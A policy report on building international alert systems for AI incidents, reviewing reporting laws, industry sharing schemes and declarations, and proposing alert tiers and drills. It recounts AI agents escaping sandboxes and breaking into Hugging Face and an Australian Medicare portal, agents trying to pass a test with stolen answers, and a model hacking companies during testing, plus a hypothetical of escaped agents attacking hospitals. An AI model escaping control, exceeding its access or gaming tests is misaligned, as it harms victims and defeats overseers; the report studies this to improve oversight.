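In September, Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Little had changed by 17 November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) listed the gaps. Karson and Koh have proposed a way to fill each one.

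| Undecided | Official position | Karson and Koh's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Serious" incidents, undefined | A sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
| Staffing | None announced | The US State Department with the government's AI testing centre; China's foreign ministry with its internet regulator |
| What follows an alert | None announced | An exchange of technical facts, with no enforceable commitments |

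The threshold in the table is high. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had got into non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's Medicare system during internal training. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. Nobody needed a large-scale response, so the event would not meet Karson and Koh's definition. But if the model had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead, Chinese security staff would have seen an intrusion from American computers and might have assumed that a spy agency was behind it. Christopher LaRoche warns, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries could misread a technical event as an attack. For a warning line between rivals, the likelihood of a misreading may be a better trigger than the amount of damage.

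The person who answers the line has to understand the message. A duty officer who is told that agents have "escaped a sandbox" needs to know that a sandbox is a sealed test environment, and needs the home number of somebody who can search a cloud company's records. So far the Treasury has led for the United States and a vice premier responsible for trade has led for China. Both have influence with their presidents, but neither office investigates AI failures, and the next tariff dispute could disrupt a channel run by trade negotiators.

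Governments will find it hardest to agree on what happens after an alert. If the United States reports that stolen model weights are on a server in Shanghai, it will want Chinese officials to freeze the server. China could reasonably ask what it is being asked to seize and whether its officials may examine the contents. The two governments could start with three modest promises: to acknowledge every alert within an hour, to say whether they are looking into it, and to report back on a fixed date. These promises would not require the recipient to do anything about the server.

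### Voluntary, narrow and in routine use

Karson and Koh want the channel to be voluntary, partly because each government would then give up little by accepting it. They worry that China might otherwise demand concessions for taking part, as they say it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to feel about equally threatened, and they see signs of that. The Trump administration moved to tighten oversight of the most advanced models after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has singled out loss of control as a worry.

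They would limit the channel to dangers that both sides share, such as malfunctions, loss of control, and theft or misuse by groups other than states. Hostile acts that one government attributes to the other would go through other channels. This limit keeps accusations off the line and probably makes the line easier to agree on. It also excludes some of the incidents that worry Washington most, such as the spying by a Chinese state-sponsored group and the illicit distillation by Chinese companies that Anthropic has reported.

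The exclusion is also hard to apply soon after a theft, when the developer rarely knows whether the thief works for a criminal gang or an intelligence service. If American officials suspected China, they would probably delay the alert because it might tip off the thief's employer, even if waiting meant losing the chance to recover the only stolen copy.

The case for routine use is stronger. Karson and Koh propose regular exchanges outside emergencies, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The missile notices between Washington and Moscow support this view, although they rested on treaties that both sides wanted for other reasons. For AI, the two offices might exchange a monthly list of newly discovered ways agents break out of tests. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, suggests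 a similar exchange, starting with technical information that isn't sensitive. Staff would learn one another's vocabulary and notice if the other side suddenly went silent.

Routine use would not have made China answer in 2023, but it might discourage a refusal, because a government that stopped answering would lose useful information as well as the emergency line. Karson and Koh also want civilian agencies to run the channel, since governments tend to suspend military contacts first when they want to show displeasure. They concede that politics could disrupt any line between the two countries.

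The line would also carry only what developers had told their own governments. Karson and Koh admit incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but would start now and improve it later because waiting for good domestic systems could take too long. That seems right for a line that requires so little, provided nobody takes silence to mean that nothing has gone wrong.

### Can either side believe an alert?

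An honest alert can help a rival. If the United States reports that a model escaped by exploiting a flaw in a widely used program, China's hackers learn about the flaw, and its AI companies learn what the model can do. Several alerts in a year would show which American developer had the weakest security. China would face the same risks if it reported its own incidents to the United States.

A dishonest alert could do more damage. A government that had deliberately attacked a rival's power grid could use the line to claim that runaway AI agents had caused the damage by accident, which might delay the rival's response by a few hours. A government could also send a false warning to make a rival shut down working systems.

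The value of an alert depends on how reluctant an attacker would be to send a false one. As an invented example, suppose Chinese officials find American AI agents in a power company's computers and think an accident and an attack are equally likely. Washington, which would always report a real accident, then reports one. If it would also always claim an accident after an attack, the officials learn nothing from the report, and the chance of an accident stays at 50 per cent. If it would make that false claim only one time in five, the chance rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83 per cent.

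The sender can make a warning more credible by including facts that an attacker could not reveal without ruining the attack, such as the addresses the agents are using, the accounts they have taken over and the commands that stop them. The recipient could check these facts within minutes. A bare statement that "an AI system has malfunctioned" is less credible because an attacker could send it without putting the operation at risk.

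Sharing these details conflicts only partly with the sender's wish to hide its weaknesses. The recipient needs to know where the agents are and how to shut them out, and much of that information is already in its own computers' records. It does not need to know how the agents got out of the laboratory, so the sender can withhold that until the developer has repaired the fault.

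## What warning arrangements exist for AI, and do they deliver?

By December 2026 several laws required AI developers to report some incidents to a government, and developers had begun to set up ways to warn one another. Governments had very few ways to warn each other. The United States and China had announced a channel, but it had not opened, and most of the other international texts from that autumn were promises to build something or to discuss building it. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June, the first warning reached Australia 83 days later, in a mailbox for tips from the public.

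### What developers must tell governments

The European Union has the broadest reporting duty. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises them (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). Unlike the duty to report outbreaks, this one carries a penalty. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

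The Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, defines "undue delay" in days. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm and runs from when the developer knows its model was involved. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The code lists the theft of model weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one has been harmed. This goes further than the Act's definition, but signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025. The five days it allows for reporting are also too long if the only stolen copy is on a rented server that the server's owner could freeze within hours.

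No US federal law clearly requires developers to report when their agents break out of a test. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will add shorter deadlines from the start of 2027, but they use essentially the same definition of an incident. Fischer and Presta say no breakout has clearly met that definition so far. The shorter deadlines will not lead to more reports if almost no incidents qualify.

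| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | AI Office | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cyber security breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| SB 53 (California) | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | The police or another suitable authority | 24 hours |
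| RAISE Act and SB 315 (from 2027) | State authorities | 72 hours |

Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the state laws require developers to report little more than the date and a brief summary of an incident. If such a report concerned an escaped agent, officials might not learn which accounts it was using, and would then have nothing useful to pass on.

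Officials who receive an incident report might not be able to pass it on. The AI Act lets the Commission and EU members exchange confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement, and Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this option. They also note that some US state laws restrict what officials can share about developers' internal use of models. Under these rules, officials in the EU or California could receive a report that an American company's AI agents had attacked a Kenyan bank and have no duty to tell Kenya.

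### What developers tell one another

The leading Western developers already have an agreement to share warnings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced it in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the three kinds of information it covers:

- flaws that someone could exploit to compromise a model's safety or security
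- threats involving unauthorised access to frontier models or tampering with them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society

The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyber attacks. Stolen weights would fall under unauthorised access, and a new way for agents to escape a test would probably count as a flaw. The institute, a US non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear how members had put the agreement into practice or how much they used it. Confidentiality may be the reason. Members are more likely to share a weakness if they know nobody will publish it, but outsiders then cannot tell how much is being shared.

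A newer proposal includes deadlines. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, has drafted a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. Members would report security incidents involving commercial or open-source AI agents. They would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, unless security or legal reasons prevented it. The exchange would inform affected organisations, look for failures that recur across companies, and publish advice.

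Pooling reports in this way would address one criticism described earlier, that current laws treat each incident separately. The exchange would also be open to companies that are more likely to be victims than culprits. Hugging Face helped to draft the proposal, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA, Red Hat and the Linux Foundation, which published it for comment. But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped from tests and hacked other companies, are not members of the alliance. If they stay out, SAFE will receive reports of their incidents mainly from the organisations their agents attack.

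Companies also disagree with some of their critics about how to handle near misses. The Frontier Model Forum argues that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses, false alarms and early signs of trouble, and that formal reporting should be for incidents above a clear threshold. Its members have an obvious interest in this, but the worry about the volume of reports is reasonable. When OpenAI searched its records in 2026 for past misbehaviour, it had to cover billions of agent runs. A law that required companies to report every odd result would give officials more reports than they could read.

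GovAI, a research organisation, wants mandatory reporting to include near misses. Google's recent conduct supports this proposal. Fischer and Presta report that its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Arnold and Llerena suggest a compromise that would require short notices for a wide range of events and more demanding reports for only a few. Developers could send many of the short notices periodically, with names removed. This would help governments see patterns, but it would be too slow for an incident that another country needed to stop.

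### What governments tell one another

The closest thing to a standing network of governments links the public bodies that test advanced AI models. It began at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Safer together*, written before the network's first meeting, proposed that members agree on how to share data and communicate in an emergency, so that they could respond quickly when an AI system failed. It also proposed a secretariat and compared three forms. One that rotated between countries might lose experience at each handover, one with a permanent home might favour its host, and one inside a body such as the UN might respond too slowly.

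The network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests research rather than an emergency line. Its members know one another and can understand technical messages, which would be useful in an alert network. But they would still need someone on duty at night and the authority to contact a cloud company or the police.

Many governments would have little to send through such a network. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led an assessment of how well 24 countries were prepared for frontier AI risks, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Their report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026), found that fewer than 30 per cent, so seven at most, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found conspicuous gaps in exchanging information across borders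 and practising for emergencies. The assessment would have missed confidential arrangements, but companies are unlikely to report incidents to an office they have never heard of.

Governments also have not agreed on what they would report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition includes near misses, whereas Qiao and colleagues count only events with harmful consequences. If an agent escaped from a test but was caught before it reached anyone else's computers, the escape would be an incident only under the first definition. In September 2026 the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio was still asking the UN Security Council for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation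 on frontier AI* (2026).

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has done the most to fill this gap. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adopt while keeping their own laws on how to respond. Shared criteria would let a regulator in Seoul compare a Korean case with a Brazilian one. The full list is too long for an emergency. An alert network would need a first message covering perhaps five of the criteria, such as which systems are affected and how to shut the intruder out.

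The OECD also runs a public monitor that finds AI incidents by scanning the news. It is useful for studying trends and doesn't depend on anyone volunteering reports. But by the time it records an incident, governments could already have learned of it from the news. It can provide early warning, as ProMED does for outbreaks, only when a story has not yet spread beyond the local press. It cannot detect a theft that no journalist has heard about.

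### What the Paris Declaration promises

On 9 November 2026 President Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video. He said afterwards that everyone had made commitments, including one to share alerts better after a serious incident, but the wording of their declaration is weaker.

In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), the signatories say they are committed to sharing information, reporting incidents and giving early warning. They describe rapid alert systems as "essential", but none promises to build one. They "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements so that these arrangements classify incidents in the same way and share timely information about serious cyber incidents, loss of control and early signs of serious harm. They also see value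 in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be".

A government could therefore sign the declaration and never send an alert without breaking its word. The text contains no deadline, contact point or secretariat, and it leaves open whether a new mechanism is needed. The only firm promise in the part on alerts is that governments will offer whistleblowers, including employees, secure and confidential channels for raising concerns without fear of retaliation. This could matter because staff at AI companies are often the first to see a danger, and a government that hears from them does not have to wait for the company to report it.

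Elsewhere in the text, developers made a more concrete promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This would help with the final step of an alert, because a developer would at least have a way to stop its agents if a foreign government traced an attack to them.

The parts of the declaration that address alerts improve on those in existing laws. They cover early signs of harm as well as harm itself, and information sharing among companies, among governments, and between companies and governments. Signatories also want to build on existing cyber security arrangements, which would save them the years Interpol needed to launch its silver notice.

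The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, published the next day, added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also includes companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. xAI and all Chinese developers are also missing from the list of signatories. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked means of enforcement. For alerts, the absence of the US and Chinese governments is a bigger problem than the lack of penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic can choose to warn the Dutch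 government themselves, but only American or Chinese officials can order someone to seize a server on their own territory.

Seven weeks earlier, more governments had signed a shorter text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission's president. They called for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" without saying who would report to whom, and wanted UN members to explore creating an institution that could bring states together when AI passed certain levels of capability. France, Britain, the United States and China were not among the first signatories. Only five countries signed both this text and the Dutch one. Australia signed only the September text, as did Singapore, whose prime minister proposed the voluntary reporting pilot.

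On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a further agreement, the "Manchester Compact". According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, along with human oversight, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the compact could reach the two governments that the other texts did not. It remains a proposal, and getting them to sign may mean weakening a promise that is already vague.

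### Who heard about the Hugging Face break-in?

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement and announced it publicly on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said publicly that the agents were its own. It also notified the EU's AI Office, while California officials said the incident fell below the threshold for a mandatory report. Most governments probably learned of the break-in from the news.

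Arnold and Llerena examined the legal definition of a reportable incident that California, New York and Illinois share, and found at least arguable reasons why the break-in did not meet it. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, but nobody was hurt and the financial loss was small.

The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has three conditions, all of which must be met:

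1. **The model used deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls.** The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But they might also have been using every available means to finish a task, without trying to hide anything.
2. **This did not happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour.** This condition was arguably met. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in a sealed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company.
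3. **The behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.** This is the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with limited losses is a long way from mass injury.

A developer would need weeks of investigation to answer these questions with confidence. Arnold and Llerena object that the law puts the investigation before the report, when the purpose of a report is to start the investigation. They would require developers to report loss of control and model theft even without harm, as well as any unexpected event that reveals a dangerous capability or a security failure. A company could then report within a day that its agents had reached the internet, without first deciding whether they had been deceptive.

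It was also unclear whether European law required a report. Fischer and Presta write that the attack arguably caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance does include cyber security breaches, but it is not binding. If the code of practice applied, OpenAI had five days to report from 20 July, when it learned that its agents were responsible.

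The AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month (Reuters, 2026). Other developers may conclude that reporting a doubtful case invites trouble, much as South Africa's neighbours could have concluded from the travel bans over Omicron, although asking for a fuller account is milder than closing a border. But OpenAI had already told the public, so the Commission might have investigated even without the report.

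GovAI's criticism goes beyond thresholds. In its September policy brief, GovAI points out that the EU does not require incidents to be independently investigated or developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. It recommends both requirements, as well as extending reporting to models in training, testing and internal use, which is where OpenAI's agents were running.

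Two of GovAI's other recommendations would have made this incident easier to understand. One would require developers to make their agents easier to identify, which might have let Hugging Face know whom to call during the attack. The other would require them to preserve specified data. OpenAI's repair of 5 July happened to wipe the agents' message board, and some of the evidence with it. GovAI also recommends testing safe harbours to encourage candid early reports. These measures would give regulators better information about the developers they supervise, but none of the brief's seven recommendations would set up a channel between governments.

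### Why did Australia hear so late?

The breach of Australia's Medicare system is a clearer test of cross-border warning, because the victim had not noticed it. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, in the early hours of 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

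| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Staff find the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Staff confirm that the portal has a flaw | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | About 19 September | 92 |
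| The prime minister tells the UN | 23 September | 96 |

About nine tenths of the delay before the prime minister's office heard came before OpenAI sent its email. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found the breach only by going back over billions of training and evaluation runs. Better monitoring of the agents might have shortened this period, but a reporting deadline would not have, because it runs from when a company discovers an incident.

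OpenAI chose to wait the next 29 days. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologised for the incident and said the company should have handled its response better. OpenAI admitted that it had waited to complete its investigation when it should have shared preliminary findings, as Fischer and Presta report. If the draft SAFE deadline of four business days had applied from 12 August, a report would have been due by 18 August, more than three weeks before the email. But that report would have gone to the exchange, and Services Australia would have depended on the exchange to pass the warning on quickly. The 72-hour rule for customers would not have helped Services Australia, because it was not OpenAI's customer.

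OpenAI then sent its warning to an address where members of the public report security problems. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, and staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox. It described a "security vulnerability", explained how a model had used it, and offered a briefing. Staff began the normal procedure for a possible flaw, testing whether it was real and working on repairs. The prime minister's office, the country's cyber security coordinator and its AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the email.

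The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), finds the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident. Officials were unsure how novel the breach was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. A contact point whose staff knew what an escaped agent was could have alerted the right people on the first day, though that would have saved only nine of the 92 days.

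The delay did no known damage, but the flaw the agent had used stayed open for almost three months, and a criminal could have found it too. OpenAI knew about the flaw for 29 of those days before the agency responsible for fixing it did.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach at the UN General Assembly, two days after publication of the September call for shared incident reporting, which he had signed. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that he later described OpenAI as constructive and open since the breach came to light, which suggests that the problem was not a lack of goodwill after the first message.

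The review recommends that Australia consider mandatory AI safety reporting with fixed deadlines, covering misaligned behaviour (an AI system pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as well as cyber incidents. In November the government backed all 18 of the review's recommendations (Ofonagoro, *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident*, 2026). It also announced an AI safety regulator (So, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, 2026) and plans to introduce legislation in 2027. The government had just endorsed shared reporting, and a voluntary warning that came too late helped persuade it to prepare binding rules of its own.

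### Who knows about the weaknesses in encryption?

A different problem arose in December 2026. AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and this information was itself dangerous because anyone who learned the details might be able to exploit the weaknesses.

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, they said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings. *The New York Times* had reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).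 The joint statement did not announce a pause.

Britain's cyber security agency also at least knew that the discoveries existed. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that the agency distinguished them from research Anthropic had published on 30 November. It also reports that US officials had urged a faster switch to new forms of encryption that week, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". None of this establishes when the companies told Washington, how Britain found out, or whether any other government received more than the public advice.

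The published research, on a newer kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers, reached every government on the same day. Within three days, the US standards agency assessed the research and said it remained confident in its standards (NIST, 2026, *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*). Publishing worked well because the result did not break the standards in use. It would have been reckless to publish a weakness that attackers could use at once. But the PHP leak in October had shown how hard it is to keep a secret among even a hundred companies.

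Telling one government first also has drawbacks. The NSA protects American communications but also intercepts foreign ones, so other countries may suspect it of wanting time to exploit a weakness before they can fix it. Their banks and hospitals rely on much the same cryptography as America's. A government not told the details could follow the public advice to switch faster, but could not work out which systems to replace first.

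## What could an AI alert network do, and where would it need binding rules?

An AI alert network could tell a hospital which intruder to look for, or a hosting company which account to freeze, within hours, but it could not make a developer admit that the intruder was its own AI agent. How much it achieved would also depend on choices its founders must make before the first incident.

### Who may send an alert, and when?

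Interpol and INFOSAN take alerts from national authorities, so an official answers for each one. But AI companies and their victims usually know about an incident before any official does, and sending every alert through a ministry adds a step. Some governments have therefore approached the companies directly. *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026) reports that countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI at a closed-door meeting in October for faster reports when AI systems carry out cyber attacks.

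A company that could send alerts might misuse them, for instance by accusing a competitor of theft. One compromise would let companies and victims write to the secretariat and their own government at the same time, but their messages would be marked as unconfirmed. Only governments could ask other governments to act.

Agreeing on what should trigger an alert is harder. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a record of a discussion among 36 experts from 12 countries, contrasts "damage-centered" definitions of an incident, which require proven harm, with "concern-centered" ones, which include near misses and hazards.

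*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes a reporting requirement that does not depend on harm. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case" with specific claims about the model's safety. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, a developer that had claimed its agents could not get out of a test would have to report the first agent to reach the internet, even if the agent had done nothing there.

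This trigger would have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were still in internal testing. To catch such cases, developers would have to write their claims before testing begins. Developers could also avoid having to report by making vague claims, so somebody would need to check the wording.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that overly broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from volunteering early signs of trouble. A network could reduce this risk by sending immediate alerts only about events that someone abroad can still act on. Other near misses could go into a monthly summary.

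### Who receives it, and who is protected?

An alert sent to everyone is likely to leak, but one sent to too few people may miss a victim. Dividing recipients into tiers is one way to manage this trade-off.

| Tier | Recipients | Contents | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The country or company that can stop the incident, and known victims | Account names, server addresses and a specific request | Within an hour |
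| 2 | All contact points, leading developers and exposed industries | How to recognise the intruder and shut it out | The same day |
| 3 | All members and, where safe, the public | The cause and how to prevent a repeat | After the repair |

Countries that rarely reach the top tier may suspect that richer members keep the best information to themselves. Speakers at a session on AI safety at the 2026 India summit stressed the role of middle powers and "global-majority" countries, and proposed an international incident-response centre, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Tier 1 includes known victims partly for this reason, since a poor country whose hospital is under attack should hear as soon as a rich one would.

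People who report incidents also need protection. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. An AI secretariat could collect and anonymize reports as NASA does, but only national regulators could waive penalties.

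Too much legal protection for companies that report incidents would shield careless ones from lawsuits by the people they harm. The experts in The Future Society's discussion left open whether a disclosure should automatically have regulatory consequences or merely add to a record of evidence. A law could bar the use of an alert in court but leave the company liable for its conduct. A hospital harmed in the incident, for example, could still sue using evidence from its own computers.

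Employees need different protection, because their employer may want them to stay quiet. The Future Society record recommends laws that void non-disclosure agreements when companies use them to stop staff from reporting AI hazards to the authorities. It also recommends that companies let staff raise concerns outside the normal chain of management.

### Queries, contributions and drills

WHO can ask a government about news reports of an outbreak. An AI secretariat with the same right could ask whether a rumoured AI escape had happened. Governments might refuse to join a network that could question them, and a false rumour could damage a company. The secretariat could limit both problems by asking privately and telling other members about an unanswered question only if two independent sources supported the rumour.

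Requiring each member to send a minimum number of alerts would discourage free-riding, but many countries have no AI incidents to report. A fairer rule would count replies to other members' queries, because any member can search its records and answer "no" within 24 hours. A member that stopped replying could lose access to the monthly summaries. It should still receive urgent alerts, since a server that someone needs to freeze may be in its territory.

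Drills would show whether the contact points work. In June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency ran a 36-hour exercise in which more than 75 countries took part, simulating an accident at a Romanian nuclear power station. An AI drill could start with an unannounced message at 3 a.m. and measure how long each country took to reach someone who could close an account. Governments may not want rivals to see slow response times, so the secretariat could give each one its results privately. But drills can't show whether a government would report a real incident that embarrassed it.

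All this costs money, which may be hard to find. Isaak Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, explains that preparing for emergencies benefits everyone a little, but a few organisations bear the cost, so they invest too little. He suggests that companies and governments exchange notes in advance on what they would do in particular situations and how they would decide. Such notes cost little, and a drill could test whether they were realistic.

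### Build now, or prepare for a crisis?

The Future Society and Chatham House, a London research institute, have both published plans that include a warning system, but they disagree about when governments will accept strong rules.

According to the Berkman Klein Center, The Future Society's plan for shared reporting, early warning and response has six pillars. The Future Society wants this infrastructure to contain incidents before they escalate, so governments and companies would have to build it before a crisis.

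In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding, enforceable coordination on many aspects of AI is close to impossible at present. They say the United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry through a treaty, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to model weights. They expect a crisis to come before binding rules. Such a crisis could briefly weaken this resistance, and governments that had prepared could use the opportunity.

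The main proposal is to have draft agreements ready before a crisis. Chatham House cites an American-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. Negotiators had a full draft years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. A draft agreement on AI would set out the main obligations in parts that could be combined to suit the crisis, and it would rely on existing enforcement bodies.

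Chatham House's other proposals cover the response itself:

- National AI safety institutes would get formal duties in a crisis, and allied countries' institutes would form joint rapid-response teams.
- Governments would get emergency powers, triggered by conditions set in advance, to demand data and temporarily restrict AI systems. Courts would supervise these powers.
- Developers would build in automatic cut-offs and shutdown switches.
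- Officials would keep private diplomatic channels open and rehearse crises together.

Both plans cover early warning and getting information from companies, but they differ on who would take part at the start. The Future Society includes international bodies and companies from the beginning, while Chatham House would first form response teams among allies that already share intelligence. A team of allies could start sooner, but without China it could do little about a server in Shanghai.

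Nuclear safety offers some support for both. In January 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting radioactive releases that might cross borders. The guidelines did not make Soviet officials report the Chernobyl explosion the following year. But they gave negotiators a text to work from, which helps explain how governments agreed on a binding convention within five months of the explosion.

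### Escaped agents, hour by hour

Suppose a company in country A is testing AI agents on a Friday evening. The agents escape and enter computers in countries B and C. All three countries belong to a voluntary alert network, and in this version everyone cooperates.

| Hour | Event or alert | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Friday, 6 p.m.) | The agents reach the internet through a flaw in a file-transfer program. | Nothing, because nobody has noticed. |
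| 2 | The agents enter a hospital group's network in B. | Still nothing. |
| 4 | The agents take over accounts at a hosting company in C and attack the hospitals from there. | Still nothing. |
| 5 | Hospital staff notice commands arriving faster than a person could type them. | Staff close some accounts and disconnect machines. |
| 6 | B alerts all contact points: "Automated intruder in a hospital group. Twelve addresses attached, three of them in C. Have you seen them today? Origin unknown." | Hospitals elsewhere block the addresses and search their records. C calls the hosting company, which closes the accounts and keeps the evidence. |
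| 8 | C alerts A and B: "The accounts took orders from these addresses in A. Whose are they?" | B blocks the addresses. A identifies the company and calls its night desk. |
| 10 | The company finds the agents and stops them. | The attack ends. |
| 11 | A alerts all contact points: "Test agents from a company here were responsible and have stopped. They used these 40 accounts. Disconnect the file-transfer program until its maker repairs it." | Victims replace passwords and other users disconnect the program. |

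The third alert names the vulnerable program but does not explain how to exploit it, so it gives criminals less help.

The example's ten-hour timetable is optimistic. It was possible because the hosting company kept useful records, B and C asked specific questions, and someone in A answered the phone at two in the morning. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face took nine days to establish whose agents had run commands on Hugging Face's servers, counting from the first command.

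If the company stays silent, the network stalls after hour 8. A's contact point asks whether the addresses belong to the company's agents, and the company's lawyers promise an answer on Monday at 9 a.m. By then, the agents could have run for another 53 hours. B and C can block each address they find, but the agents can move to a hosting company in a fourth country. The network can help people defend themselves, but it cannot stop the agents at their source. A's officials can do that only if national law lets them demand an answer and order a shutdown.

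The result is worse if A's government knows what happened and hides it, perhaps because its armed forces use the same model. B and C can ask again, and after 24 hours the secretariat can tell other members that A has not replied, but nobody in the network can require A to do anything. The company could contact the hospitals itself, unless its government has told it not to.

When A stays silent, the others also miss the most valuable alert. If the company had noticed the escape at hour 1 and A had immediately warned everyone about the file-transfer program, the hospital group might have disconnected it before the agents arrived. B and C could not have sent that warning, because nothing had happened to them yet.

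### Stolen weights against the clock

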